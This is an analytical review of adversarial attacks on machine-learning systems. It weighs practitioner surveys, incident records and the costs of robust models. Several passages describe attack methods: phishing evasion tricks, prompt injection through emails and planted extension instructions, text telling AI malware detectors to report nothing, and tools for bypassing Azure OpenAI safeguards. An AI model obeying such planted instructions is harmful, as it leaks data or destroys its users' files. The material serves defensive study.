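*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) makes the fullest argument for the practitioners' view. The team came from two universities, Meta, Norton and the AI security company Robust Intelligence. They argue that researchers usually imagine an attacker facing a single model, whereas a real attacker faces a large system and looks for the easiest way through it.

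Their first example is Facebook's defense against spam. Suppose that a spammer wants to post an image with a link. The post has to get past four layers:

1. The automation layer checks whether a program is doing the posting. This also stops an attacker who sends many queries in a short time to learn how a model responds.
2. The access layer looks for fake accounts, hijacked accounts and stolen login tokens.
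3. The activity layer compares the account's behavior with that of normal users, including how fast it acts and whom it interacts with.
4. The application layer examines the content itself, for instance for nudity or hate speech. The neural networks that researchers typically attack are in this layer.

A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer of Facebook's defenses was responsible. The layers also share information, so an account that looks slightly suspicious may get a lower posting limit. Facebook may remove the post, ban the user, demand a CAPTCHA or wait, and the same post can get different responses at different times. An attacker who needs consistent answers from a model would learn little from these responses.

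Few companies have Facebook's resources, and an attacker faces fewer obstacles at a bank with one fraud classifier and some hand-written rules. The example also describes how the layers work but does not include a measurement of how much spam gets past them.

The second example does include successful attacks. A security company sells a detector that uses several image classifiers to recognize phishing pages, which imitate a real company's site to steal passwords. When the detector's score is uncertain, a human analyst reviews the page. The researchers limited their search to the 40 sites that phishers imitated most in July 2022. That month the detector analyzed hundreds of thousands of pages and was uncertain about 9,174. Two of the researchers looked through the uncertain pages and stopped after about 4,600, when they had found 100 that could be adversarial examples. The other pages they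 looked at were unusual for different reasons, such as a new logo.

The 100 pages relied on simple tricks. The phishers altered the style of the company's name in 25 cases, blurred the logo in 23 and cropped images in 20. Others left out the name or logo, or misspelled words the detector looks for, such as "Passwrd" for "Password". Phishers have used similar tricks against text-recognition software for decades, and none of them requires calculating a gradient.

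Apruzzese and colleagues accept that they can't rule out that attackers used gradients, because they can't tell from a finished page how it was made. A bigger problem is that they studied only pages the detector was uncertain about. A fully successful attack would have made the detector confident that the page was legitimate, so no analyst would have seen it. The study is therefore better evidence about partly successful attacks than about fully successful ones.

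Two competitions also suggest that attackers can do well without advanced mathematics. In 2020, contestants tried to hide 50 malicious programs from a set of detectors. The winners embedded the malware in other programs and got all their samples past every detector, including the one that had won the defensive half of the competition and stopped 77% of all the malware submitted.

In the 2021 competition, contestants altered ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams succeeded completely. The winners needed only 320 queries, but they finished on the last of 42 days and relied on expert knowledge of web pages. The fourth-placed team used 9,982 queries, probably with an automated method that took much less human effort. Researchers often measure the effort an attack takes by counting queries, which leaves out the attacker's time and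 skill.

Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, made a related argument in a Twitter discussion that Apruzzese and colleagues reproduce. According to Berlin, calculating an adversarial example takes fewer resources than building a tool that produces many varied attacks with no telltale pattern. Berlin bet that Sophos would block most published attacks within hours if criminals used them at scale, and asked why anyone should prioritize them when many attacks that were more common already got past detection.

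Battista Biggio, a prominent researcher in the field, replied that such work still makes things harder for attackers. Apruzzese and colleagues think that Berlin and Biggio had different attackers in mind. A company like Sophos worries about attacks on thousands of customers at once, which leave a pattern it can recognize. Researchers often imagine a subtle attacker with one target. Berlin's argument would therefore reassure a bank about mass fraud, but less about a patient thief who attacks thirty customers.

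Apruzzese and colleagues recommend that companies estimate how likely an attack is from its costs and benefits to the attacker, then weigh the likely damage against the cost of a defense. Few researchers provide the information this requires. The team reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defenses from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of these, 89% considered only deep learning, 63% used images, and only a fifth tested real systems. A practitioner who uses decision trees to classify payments could reasonably find most of this work irrelevant.

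The evidence that attackers use simple tricks may justify dismissing gradient-based attacks, but it doesn't justify the broader conclusion many practitioners draw, that evasion itself is irrelevant. A phisher who blurs a logo so that a classifier misjudges the page has carried out an evasion attack, with or without a gradient. The distinction also affects which defense makes sense. Adversarial training against tiny pixel changes may do little about a missing logo, so the security company might do better to train its detector on blurred and cropped logos.

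### How much access outsiders have

Practitioners who dismissed poisoning and evasion most often said that outsiders had no access. To find out how often this is true, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 practitioners between April and July 2023 for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*. They asked whether outsiders could reach the training data, send inputs to the model, see its outputs or obtain the model itself, and compared the answers with the access that published attacks require.

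The researchers considered six attacks: poisoning, backdoors, evasion, model stealing, membership inference and attribute inference, which reveals general properties of the training data. Some participants had systems that met the conditions for each of them. But published attacks often assume more access than outsiders usually have:

- For evasion, only 4.1% of participants gave outsiders both the model and the ability to send inputs. The share rises to 34.6% for attacks that do not require the model itself.
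- About 37% allowed outsiders no queries, 16% allowed fewer than 100 and another 16% set no limit. Only 13% were in between. Yet nine of 11 published evasion attacks that work without the model's internals needed at least 100 queries, as did 35 of 40 model-stealing attacks.
- In a review of 16 poisoning papers, every attack altered at least 10% of the training data, and 13 altered between 10% and 30%. An attacker who can change 1% of a company's data could not use them.

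A quarter of participants gave outsiders no access of any kind. These participants have good reason to dismiss evasion and model stealing by outsiders, although an employee could still attempt either.

Outsiders' lack of access is less reassuring for poisoning. About 72% of participants said outsiders could not access their training data. But only 47% of this group used no data from public sources, and a tenth took more than three-quarters of their data from public sources. Someone could poison this data without entering the company's database, by editing a public web page before the company collects it. Also, 48% of all participants adapted models that somebody else had trained, which could already contain a backdoor.

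Grosse and colleagues found no link between participants' knowledge of security and how much access outsiders had. Companies probably restrict access mostly for commercial or technical reasons. If so, the protection this gives against attacks is partly accidental, and a company could lose it by offering customers a new way to query the model.

The share of systems open to attack could be higher than the survey found, because participants reported on their own systems and may not have known every way an attacker could gain access. A quarter of participants also skipped at least one of the four access questions.

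### The case of network intrusion detection

Recent work on intrusion detectors, which scan network traffic for signs of an attack, supports the view that evasion can be very difficult. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026) identifies the attacker's lack of direct control over the detector's input as the main obstacle. The detector condenses packets, the small units of data that make up network traffic, into a list of features, such as the length of a connection and the number of bytes in each direction. An attacker may be able to calculate which features to change but can change them only through the packets they send.

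Turning the desired features into packets is hard because the attacker does not control features that depend on the target's replies. Features also depend on each other, so an attacker can't make a connection longer while shortening the gaps between packets in both directions. The packets also need valid headers, or a computer will discard them. Finally, they must still do harm, and changing the text of a malicious database command will probably disable it.

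Outsiders can't easily learn by trial and error either, because the detector sends its alerts to the network's administrators. elShehaby and Matrawy add that an attacker who somehow gained access to the alerts could try different changes and wouldn't need a gradient.

They identify three approaches that might still work:

- making random changes to the traffic
- inferring the detector's decisions indirectly from its side effects
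- training a stand-in model on up-to-date data like the target's

In their experiments, continually retraining the detector on recent data could also weaken gradient-based attacks, even without adversarial training. Many organizations retrain anyway to keep up with changing traffic. But retraining can help an attacker. In Paladini and colleagues' simulations, it let small thefts into the bank's training data.

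In their study of simpler detectors, elShehaby and Matrawy also describe gradient-based attacks as impractical in this field and blind changes as the most practical option. This is not independent support, because they wrote both papers, and both cite Apruzzese and colleagues on the lack of evidence that real attackers use gradients.

The difficulty also does not apply to every field. Carminati and colleagues' attack overcame a similar obstacle at banks, although it required a month of the victim's payment history, which many thieves would not have.

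### Sound and mistaken grounds

Some practitioners dismissed an attack because they misunderstood how it works. In the survey of 139 practitioners, five of the 49 replies that dismissed evasion referred to the training data, for instance to its high quality. Good training data does not prevent evasion, because the attacker alters an input after training.

Mink and colleagues found similar errors. The contractor's employee who thought evasion required deep access to internal systems overlooked the company's public interface. The banking manager who relied on the security team worried mainly about a data breach, but a dishonest client might have caused one by extracting private training data through ordinary queries.

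Even after Mink and colleagues gave participants a definition and several examples of the attacks, some still misunderstood what an attacker needed or which defenses would help. Only a detailed discussion cleared this up. Grosse and colleagues' respondents had only two sentences of explanation, so some of those who said that outsiders lacked access may also have misunderstood what an attacker needed.

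The 40 respondents who said they knew about adversarial machine learning rated the real attacks as significantly more relevant than the other 99 did. Understanding the attacks may have made them more worried, or they may have studied the attacks because they were already worried or worked on more exposed systems. Grosse and colleagues could not tell which explanation was correct.

Whether a ground is sound depends on the system:

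| Ground | Sound if | Mistaken if |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can't reach the training data | The company produces and labels all of it | The company uses public data or retrains on customers' behavior |
| Outsiders can't reach the model | Only trusted staff supply its inputs and see its outputs | Outsiders can supply an input, even if they never see the model |
| Nobody has a motive | A wrong answer would not benefit anyone outside | The answer decides whether someone gets money, a job or access |
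| Ordinary security is enough | An attacker would have to break in | An attacker can use the system as an authorized customer |

A company can check most of these facts itself, but motive is harder to judge because the company has never met the potential attackers. The data scientist in military intelligence told Mink and colleagues that adversarial machine learning "sounds like a boogeyman to a lot of engineers", although the data scientist's own team saw such attacks all the time. A company that has never noticed an attack has good evidence that nobody is interested in attacking it only if it would have noticed one.

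No study has compared practitioners' reasons with the systems they were describing, so nobody knows how often they are right to dismiss the attacks. Researchers could find out by interviewing practitioners who consider evasion irrelevant and then testing whether an outsider could send their models an altered input.

### Attacks that need only text

The argument that attacks are too difficult to carry out is much weaker for language models. An attacker can type an attack directly into a chatbot, whereas attacking an intrusion detector requires turning a desired change in features into working packets. The chatbot attacker does not need a gradient and can try different wordings until one works, as participants in Nasr and colleagues' contest did.

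Prompt injection also weakens the argument that outsiders have no access. Suppose a company builds an assistant for its own staff, and the assistant reads incoming email. Outsiders can't query it, but anyone who knows an employee's address can send an email with hidden instructions, and the assistant will process them. The attacker doesn't need to see the answer if the assistant can forward files or make payments.

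Apruzzese and colleagues argue that attackers prefer easy methods. For these systems, that preference is a reason to expect adversarial attacks, because writing a persuasive instruction is easy. Their point about layers still applies, however. An assistant that can only summarize messages is much less useful to an attacker than one that can send money, and a company can require a person to approve each payment. FAR.AI's estimates also suggest that the best-protected models are still hard to jailbreak reliably.

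The surveys provide little evidence of how practitioners judge these newer risks. Grosse and colleagues did not send their 2023 questionnaire to people who said they worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, and most of the earlier interviews concerned models that made forecasts or classified data. People who build assistants today may have different reasons for dismissing attacks, and a lack of outside access will less often be a valid reason.

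## How often attacks occur and whether firms would notice them

Practitioners who dismiss adversarial attacks often argue that they have never seen one. Bieringer and colleagues interviewed startup employees, one of whom worked on a product that lets people upload images. This employee thought users might try to get around the product's rules, but was not concerned about poisoning because the company had "not observed that much yet".

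Most firms without defenses have made a reasonable choice if attacks are rare, but a badly informed one if attacks are common and the firms overlook them.

### What practitioners report

The best figures come from the survey of 139 practitioners by Grosse and colleagues. Asked whether they had encountered a circumvention of their AI systems or workflows, 24 respondents (17.3%) said yes, and eight of them had seen more than four. The researchers also asked for a short description:

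| What the respondent described | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Evasion | 3 |
| Poisoning | 2 |
| Data breach | 6 |
| Other ordinary security problem, such as stolen computing power | 4 |
| Nothing, or too little to classify | 9 |

Only five respondents (3.6%) described an adversarial attack, and some of these cases may have been accidents. Two of the three evasion cases were image recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. In the third, job seekers had spammed a recruitment system to improve their strategy. One of the two poisoning reports was vague. In the other, a partner company's employees, who labeled training data and felt threatened by automation, had stalled or sabotaged the work.

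The share falls to 2.2% without the two vehicle cases and rises to 10.1% if all nine unclear replies concerned adversarial attacks. The count leaves out incidents that respondents mentioned elsewhere in the questionnaire. One respondent had watched users try different comments to learn what triggered the abuse and spam filters, then share their findings. Another had seen something that looked like poisoning but turned out to be a badly configured filter.

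The question did not specify a period, so none of these figures is an annual rate. They also count at least 56 respondents whose organizations had no models in production yet. If all five reports came from the remaining respondents, they would represent at least 6% of that group.

### What a firm would notice

Mink and colleagues interviewed 21 practitioners, none of whom monitored their models for adversarial attacks. Only one had tested for weaknesses before release. Several did not monitor their deployed models at all. Others tracked accuracy, compared current data with the previous month's, or waited for clients to complain. One participant invited colleagues to try any input and offered a treat to whoever broke the model. Such tests can reveal weaknesses, but participants mostly looked for accidental problems, such as negative numbers or unexpected formats.

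The bank's fraud classifier shows why monitoring accuracy is a poor way to detect attacks. Suppose it scores 100,000 transfers a day, of which 100 are frauds. It catches 80 frauds, misses 20 and wrongly flags 480 legitimate transfers, so it makes 500 errors and is 99.5% accurate. If a thief then sends 20 more fraudulent transfers, altered to evade the classifier, and all of them get through, accuracy falls to 99.48%. The daily number of errors rises or falls by about 20 by chance alone, so nobody watching accuracy on a dashboard would notice the attack.

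The dashboard may not show even this small drop, because the bank counts each theft as a legitimate transfer, correctly classified, until someone disputes it.

The share of frauds caught is a more sensitive measure. Once customers have disputed the 20 thefts, it falls from 80% to 67%, a drop that is unlikely to be due to chance. But if the thief had sent only five transfers, it would have fallen to 76%, which is well within normal variation.

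A large poisoning attack is easier to notice. If it caused the retrained classifier to misjudge one more transfer in every hundred, the bank would have 1,000 extra errors a day and accuracy would drop to 98.5%. Mink and colleagues expect monitoring to reveal attacks that significantly change a model's performance or require repeated queries, though only after some damage. They add that subtle evasions may go undiscovered. A poisoning attack aimed at a few customers would be about as hard to detect as the 20 thefts. Model stealing and membership inference need not cause any errors, so a firm would have to look for unusual patterns of queries.

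A firm may also notice the harm but misunderstand the cause. A cybersecurity employee told Bieringer and colleagues about "common criminals doing semi-automated fraud using gaps in the AI or the processes". The employee had seen many intentional circumventions, but none that took a systematic, scientific approach, and thought the criminals had probably never heard of adversarial machine learning. A less attentive company might have recorded these cases as ordinary fraud.

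The share of survey respondents who report an attack is roughly the share who suffered one multiplied by the chance of noticing it. In the survey, 3.6% reported an attack. If half of victims notice, about 7% suffered one. If only one in ten notices, the figure is 36%. Nobody has measured this chance, so the survey is compatible with attacks being rare or fairly common. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* asserts that cyberattacks on machine learning systems are significantly more frequent than many practitioners know, but it gives no count.

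There is some evidence against the idea that many attacks go unnoticed. If people missed many attacks because they did not know about adversarial machine learning, those who knew about it should report more. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, the 40 respondents who knew about it did not report significantly more circumventions than the other 99. However, the test covered every kind of circumvention, including some that people can notice without special knowledge, such as theft of computing power. Only 24 people reported any circumvention, so the test could also have missed a moderate difference.

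A practitioner could also argue that if a firm does not notice an attack, the damage is too small to worry about. This is reasonable when the firm would bear the loss and see it in its accounts. It is less convincing when the harm falls on someone else, as when an attacker infers that a patient's record is in a medical dataset, or when the harm appears much later, as when a competitor uses a copied model.

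### Documented attacks and what might have stopped them

The best-known criminal case involves face recognition. In *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalog of attacks on AI systems that the US nonprofit MITRE maintains, the target is the Shanghai tax office's face recognition service, and the security team at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, only reported the case. Mink and colleagues instead describe it as an evasion of Ant Group's own systems.

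In 2018, two people began a fraud that collected $77 million. They hijacked the camera feed that a service used to check identities, set up a shell company and sent false invoices through the tax system. According to Raff and colleagues, they used stolen photographs and deepfakes that imitated a live person's responses.

Adversarial training would probably not have stopped the thieves, because their videos showed the face of the person whose identity they had stolen. The software matched the face correctly but failed to detect that the person was not in front of the camera. A detector for fake video, which would count as an adversarial defense, might have helped. Raff and colleagues recommend fingerprints or, preferably, a cryptographic key issued in person, neither of which requires a more robust model.

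A fraud against California's unemployment office exploited a similar weakness. A man obtained forged driver's licenses that combined other people's details with photographs of himself in wigs. He then wore the same wig as in the license photograph when he took each selfie for the identity service ID.me, which compared the two pictures. He collected at least $3.4 million. Both pictures showed the same man, so a more robust face matcher would also have matched them, and the service needed to detect the forged licenses instead.

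The usual example of poisoning comes from VirusTotal, a website where people submit suspicious files and security companies share the results. In the case recorded by MITRE, researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, malware that locks a victim's files and demands payment. Someone had used a tool to generate many variants of one file and submitted them within a short time. Some variants could not run, but detectors still classified them as ransomware. A company that trained its own detector on these labels could have taught it to flag harmless files.

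Mink and colleagues write that attackers poisoned VirusTotal's detection system so that it mistook benign files for malware, but nobody has shown that this happened. MITRE names no attacker or motive, cites no references and doesn't report that any detector became worse. Filtering the training data would probably have been an adequate defense. The variants shared a compile time and much of their code, so a company could have removed near-duplicates and files that did not run. Its size also made the attack conspicuous, as one would expect from the bank example.

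In February 2026 Anthropic reported a form of model stealing in which three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, used about 24,000 accounts and 16 million queries to train their own models on Claude's answers. The accounts averaged fewer than 700 queries each, so a limit on each account would have to be very strict to prevent this. Monitoring that links related accounts is more promising. Making Claude more resistant to altered inputs would not have helped, because the companies wanted its normal answers.

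### What incident records include

MITRE labels each ATLAS case as an incident or an exercise. Among the first 64 cases, 46 are exercises, in which researchers attacked a system to show that it was possible, and 18 are incidents. About nine of the incidents were deliberate attempts to fool, corrupt or copy a model, or to bypass its safeguards. The earliest dates from 2016, when Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post abuse. Most of the remaining incidents were ordinary security problems, such as stolen passwords for language model services, malware hidden in model files, and servers left open to the internet.

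The gap between exercises and incidents is widest for prompt injection. More than 20 of the 46 exercises used it, mostly against chatbots, office assistants and coding tools. In one, EchoLeak, researchers showed that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot send out confidential data even if the recipient never opened the email. Microsoft fixed the flaw, and there was no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

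In only two of the 18 incidents did someone plant instructions for another person's language model to follow, and neither attempt worked:

- In June 2025 the security company Check Point found a malware prototype containing text that told AI-based detectors to report no malware. The models it tested did not fall for it.
- In July 2025 someone used a GitHub access token with excessive permissions to insert instructions into an extension for Amazon's coding assistant, Q. They told the assistant to delete files and cloud resources. Amazon released the altered version four days later and acknowledged the problem six days after that. A syntax error had kept the code from running.

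Better access control would have prevented the Amazon incident. Amazon acknowledged the malicious instructions ten days after they were inserted, which suggests that even a large technology company can be slow to notice such instructions in its own product.

A group that Microsoft calls Storm-2139 collected exposed customer credentials and built tools to bypass the safeguards on Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service. The group's customers used these tools to make sexual images of celebrities, among other things, and Microsoft sued the group. The group needed both the stolen credentials and the tools, so ordinary security and an adversarial defense could each have made the attacks harder.

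These counts cannot be turned into a rate, because MITRE draws its cases from public reports and submissions and does not know how many systems run without incident. Security companies also have a commercial reason to publicize their demonstrations. Victims may prefer to keep quiet, and the counts can't include attacks that nobody noticed.

Other features of the records can make attacks look more common than they are. Trend Micro, a security company, described one of its submissions as based on "a real-world data poisoning attack", but MITRE classes the case as an exercise. The company's researchers had found thousands of exposed storage sites, some containing models that an attacker could have altered. Adding up the cases in several databases would also count some of them twice. For example, AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, includes the VirusTotal case and labels it as an ATLAS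 case study.

Raff and colleagues applied a stricter filter to ATLAS, removing cases that had no detailed reference or relied only on human effort, and added some prominent research papers. Of the eight cases they examined, researchers carried out six, and one was Google's accusation that Microsoft's Bing had copied its search results. The tax office fraud was the only attack by criminals. They found no case of poisoning by an attacker with minimal access to the system.

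The review by Raff and colleagues supports the view that sophisticated attacks are rare, but it leaves out some of the most relevant evidence. It excluded Microsoft's chatbot Tay, for example, because people had manipulated it by hand. Criminals seem to prefer simple methods, so a review that excludes manual attacks will understate how often people manipulate models.

MITRE has tried to make it easier for victims to report attacks. IT Brew's *MITRE debuts AI incident-sharing initiative* (2024) describes a new channel meant to provide more data on how AI systems are "attacked in the wild". Anyone can submit an incident, according to Dark Reading, and organizations that do may be considered for membership. Trusted contributors receive anonymized reports, and MITRE (2024) compares the scheme to its existing programs for software vulnerabilities and aviation safety. MITRE (2025) planned faster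 sharing the following year, with more data from real-world observations. Anonymity removes one reason for firms to stay silent, but a voluntary scheme still misses the attacks that they do not notice or choose not to report.

### How to find out

Routine logging would help firms recognize attacks they now miss. A bank, for example, could store each transfer with the classifier's score and the eventual outcome. After confirming a fraud, it could search for similar transfers that the classifier had passed and check whether the thief had first sent small payments to test the system. Investigators could then distinguish many evasions from ordinary errors, but the bank would have another large store of sensitive data to protect.

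The bank could also measure its chance of noticing an attack by sending altered transfers through the system without warning the staff. Suppose the staff notice two out of ten, and find four real attacks in a year. If real attacks are as hard to notice as the planted ones, about 20 real attacks occurred that year.

Mandatory incident reports would reveal attacks that firms know about but keep secret, but not attacks that firms overlook, and a firm that wanted to avoid reporting might stop looking. Regulators would learn more if firms also had to state how many models they run and how they monitor them. The forms would need to separate deliberate attacks from malfunctions, since some people who reported incidents to Grosse and colleagues were unsure which they had seen.

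Of the ways to look for attacks, random audits depend least on what a firm already suspects. Raff and colleagues recommend thoroughly checking a random sample of a model's predictions to estimate an upper limit on how common attacks are. If reviewers check n predictions and find no attacks, they can be 95% confident that attacks affect less than about 3/n of all predictions, or about 0.1% if n is 3,000.

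At a bank with 100,000 transfers a day, however, a rate of up to 0.1% could still mean 100 attacks a day. To rule out an average of more than one a day, reviewers would have to check 300,000 transfers. They could reduce the work by sampling more heavily from risky groups, such as large payments to new recipients, and weighting the results to correct for this. The sample must also include transfers that the classifier confidently accepted, because a fully successful evasion would be among them. The bank would have to ask the customer whether each payment was genuine, since a successful theft can look just like an ordinary transfer.

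## When a robust model is worth its cost

A company that never considered adversarial attacks may still be right to leave its model undefended. Raff and colleagues recommend against building a robust model in most cases, both in a 2023 preprint and in a revised version published in 2025 at AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society. To support this, they give a formula for weighing the accuracy a robust model loses against the attacks it stops, and they describe cheaper ways to prevent the same attacks.

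### The break-even point

Suppose a normal model has accuracy A, and a share p of all inputs are attacks. The robust model's accuracy is lower by z. An ordinary error costs c, and an error caused by an attacker costs r times as much. Raff and colleagues assume that every attack fools the normal model, while the robust model gets attacked inputs wrong only as often as ordinary ones. The average cost per input is then:

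- normal model: c(1 − p)(1 − A) + rcp
- robust model: c(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + rcp(1 − A + z)

Switching to the robust model adds c(1 − p)z in errors on ordinary inputs and saves rcp(A − z) on attacked ones. Setting the two equal gives the largest acceptable loss of accuracy:

z = rpA / (1 − p + rp)

When both kinds of error are equally harmful, r is 1 and the formula simplifies to z = pA. In Raff and colleagues' example, the normal model's accuracy (A) is 95% and the share of inputs that are attacks (p) is 1%. The robust model can lose at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy, so it must be at least 94.05% accurate.

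Equal costs are unrealistic, as Raff and colleagues acknowledge. If a bank approves a loan by mistake, an honest customer may return the money or a court can compel it, but a fraudster may have moved it to a country that won't cooperate. A higher r changes the result a great deal. For a normal model with 95% accuracy, the largest acceptable losses are:

| Share of inputs that are attacks | r = 1 | r = 100 |
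|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.95 points | 48 points |
| 0.1% | 0.095 points | 8.6 points |
| 0.01% | 0.0095 points | 0.9 points |

If r = 100 and 1% of inputs are attacks, a robust model would break even despite being wrong more than half the time. If only 0.01% are attacks, it would have to be right about 94% of the time. When rp is small, the acceptable loss is roughly rpA, so making attacks ten times rarer has about the same effect as making them ten times less harmful.

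Both versions of the paper have a misprint that omits a z in the step before z = pA. As printed, the equation would hold for r = 1 only if pA were 1, which would require a perfect model that receives nothing but attacks. The result is still correct. However, Raff and colleagues also write that a robust model is most beneficial when the normal model is least accurate, and their formula implies the opposite. The acceptable loss rises with A, because an inaccurate robust model would misjudge many of the attacked inputs anyway.

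Robust training also costs more. If the extra cost is D per prediction and r is 1, the robust model is worth using only when each error costs at least D / (Ap − z). If z is as large as Ap, the robust model saves nothing on errors, and no cost per error is high enough to justify it. The equation printed for this case should add the robust model's errors on attacked inputs, but it subtracts them, which would count them as a gain. The 2023 preprint by Raff and colleagues has the same sign error, but their conclusion follows from the correct sign.

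Suppose a bank scores 100,000 transfers a day with A = 0.95, p = 0.01 and z = 0.005. If robust training adds $1 million every quarter, D is about 11 cents, and an error must cost at least $24 for the robust model to be worth using. If robust training adds $400 a quarter, which is closer to the cost for a small model, that threshold falls to about one cent. For small models in heavy use, the lost accuracy therefore matters far more than the cost of training.

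### When attacks only sometimes succeed

Real attacks sometimes fail against normal models and often succeed against robust ones. If a share t of attacks fools the normal model and a share s fools the robust one, switching saves rcp(t − s), and the largest acceptable loss becomes:

z = rp(t − s) / (1 − p)

If every attack fools the normal model, a robust model is worth using when it lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs by less than rp(1 − s) / (1 − p). Here p is the share of inputs that are attacks, s is the share of attacks that fool the robust model, and r is how many times as harmful an error on an attack is as an error on an ordinary input. The most robust model in Bunzel's comparison of small-photograph classifiers still fails on about 25% of attacked images, and its ordinary accuracy is 5.9 points below that of the best normal model. If both kinds of error are equally harmful (r = 1),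 it would be worth using only if attacks made up more than 7.3% of inputs. If errors on attacks are 100 times as harmful (r = 100), the threshold falls to 0.08%.

Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021), in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier*, had already derived the same condition for the case where adversarial and ordinary errors cost the same. They calculate that Mądry and colleagues' robust model is worth using only if more than about 17% of inputs are attacks, and that a variant of adversarial training that takes less compute is worth using above about 10%. They think the real share could be as low as 1%. At that share, Mądry and colleagues' model would break even if an adversarial error cost about 20 times as much as an ordinary one, which seems plausible for a bank but less so for a service that sorts holiday photographs.

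t matters as much as s, because a defense provides no benefit against attacks that would have failed anyway. Raff and colleagues cite tests in which attackers with imperfect knowledge of the model succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for those with full knowledge. If only a third of attacks fool the normal model, stopping all of them justifies only a third as much loss in accuracy as it would if every attack succeeded.

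### Which attacks call for a robust model

Raff and colleagues rate nine combinations of attack and attacker. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, its defenses and its training data. A gray-box attacker knows some of this, and a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the answers.

| Attack | Black-box | Gray-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Unrealistic | Unrealistic | Impractical |
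| Extracting training data or the model | Solvable | Solvable | Impractical |
| Evasion | Realistic | Realistic | Impractical |

They recommend a robust model only where the attack is "realistic". They call an attack "solvable" if another tool deals with it well, "unrealistic" if it is unlikely unless the company is negligent, and "impractical" if it would cost the attacker too much.

Raff and colleagues call white-box attacks impractical because anyone with that much access has easier options. Someone who can secretly alter a hospital's scans to change a diagnosis could simply alter the patient's record. This reasoning fails when a company releases its model to the public. Researchers took apart an antivirus product from Cylance and found text that its list of trusted programs relied on. When they added this text to malicious files, the detector accepted the files. Raff and colleagues agree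 that robust methods were among the few workable remedies, because Cylance had to give customers access to its product.

The "solvable" rating is convincing for training data, which differential privacy can protect, but less so for model stealing, which it can only slow down. Raff and colleagues add that building a model is easier than stealing one. This may be true of a simple classifier, but it is harder to believe of the largest language models, since Anthropic says three competitors used 16 million queries to copy Claude's abilities.

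Practitioners rate poisoning as unrealistic partly because companies can check who labels their data and return to an earlier version. Simulations by Paladini and colleagues showed that a bank that retrains on its customers' transfers is more exposed to poisoning than this reasoning suggests.

The ratings are based on the researchers' judgment and, according to the revised version, describe an average company. Raff and colleagues make exceptions for banks, governments and their suppliers, and companies whose models become part of other companies' products. They would therefore advise the bank in the running example to identify its riskiest models and consider making them robust. They also want other companies to plan for robustness in the long term, because if everything around a model gets more secure, attacking the model itself will eventually become the easiest option.

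### Changing the system instead of the model

A company can often lower p by changing the system around the model, and Raff and colleagues suggest doing this first. A service can discourage evasion by requiring a credit card or a cryptographic key before it accepts input. It can also add hand-written rules, or retrain often enough that an attack is outdated before the attacker benefits from it. Finally, it can look for customers whose behavior makes no sense. For example, a translation service might investigate a user in France who queries many language pairs, none of which includes French.

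A company can protect stored training data by digitally signing each example together with its label. If anyone changes either, the signature no longer matches. An attacker would then have to corrupt new examples before the company signs them, or take a job as a labeler. But signatures would not stop a thief who poisons a bank's classifier with small thefts, because the bank itself would sign the wrong labels.

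Differential privacy reduces accuracy less when individual records do not stand out, so a company can limit the loss by merging rare categories into one called "other". It can also keep its original data offline and work with a subtly marked copy, which makes stolen data easier to recognize.

Payments offer some evidence that such measures work. The law in the European Economic Area (EEA) requires strong customer authentication, a form of two-factor authentication. The European Central Bank and the European Banking Authority (2025) reported that card fraud was 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the EEA, where this law does not apply. Part of the gap may be fraud that moved outside the EEA because protection is weaker there.

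Samsinger and colleagues' model of the attacker shows how a change in the system can complement a robust model. An attack is profitable if its success rate exceeds (o + l) / (g + l), where g is the gain from success, l the loss from failure and o the cost of an attempt. Suppose a thief gains €400 from a successful transfer, loses a hijacked account worth €50 if the bank blocks the transfer, and spends €10 on each attempt. The threshold is 60/450, or about 13%, so a robust classifier that lets 25% of attacks through would not deter this thief.

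If the bank also limits first payments to a new recipient to €100, the threshold rises to 60/150, or 40%, and the thief loses money on average. In this example the bank needs both measures, because with a normal classifier that every attack fools, the thief would still make €90 each time despite the limit.

In other cases, a design change makes the robust model unnecessary. With r = 100 and 0.1% attacks, a robust model is worth using only if it loses no more than 8.6 points of accuracy. If a sign-up requirement keeps out nine of every ten attacks, that limit falls to 0.9 points, and most robust models lose more than that.

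Design changes also have costs. *ConfGuard* (2026) reports the costs of a check outside a language model that reviews the model's decisions about machine maintenance. Under one combined attack, the check cut the average cost per decision from $1,065 to $55. Without an attack, the protected system cost $6.90 per decision because of staff reviews and unnecessary maintenance. Even if an unprotected system cost nothing in normal use, the check would pay for itself once about 0.7% of decisions came under attack. But attackers can also exploit the check by forcing it to keep passing decisions to staff, which cost $43 per decision in labor and produced no useful maintenance.

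A strict defense can also prevent useful work. In tests of *CapLite* (2026), a defense for agents that run on small language models, no attack succeeded, but the agents completed only 29% of the tasks in which they were attacked. With Progent, a more permissive defense, they completed 40.6%, but 676 attacks succeeded. As with a classifier, the better choice depends on r.

### When nobody knows how common attacks are

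The formula depends heavily on p, which companies rarely know. Samsinger and colleagues note that neither side knows how many inputs an attacker can influence. With r = 100, a company that cannot tell whether attacks make up 1% or 0.01% of its inputs does not know whether to accept a loss of 48 points or one of less than a point. Random audits could narrow this range, but few companies have probably done them.

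The Paypers reports that fraud made up about 0.002% of the value of European payments in 2024, which gives a rough estimate of how often payment models are attacked. If the share by number were the same and every fraud were an adversarial attack, then with r = 100 a robust model could lose only about 0.2 points and still be worth using. To justify losing one point, an adversarial error would have to cost more than 500 times as much as an ordinary one. This is possible if the ordinary error is a false alarm that a text message resolves. The reported figure presumably leaves out attempts that banks blocked, so the true share of attacks could be higher.

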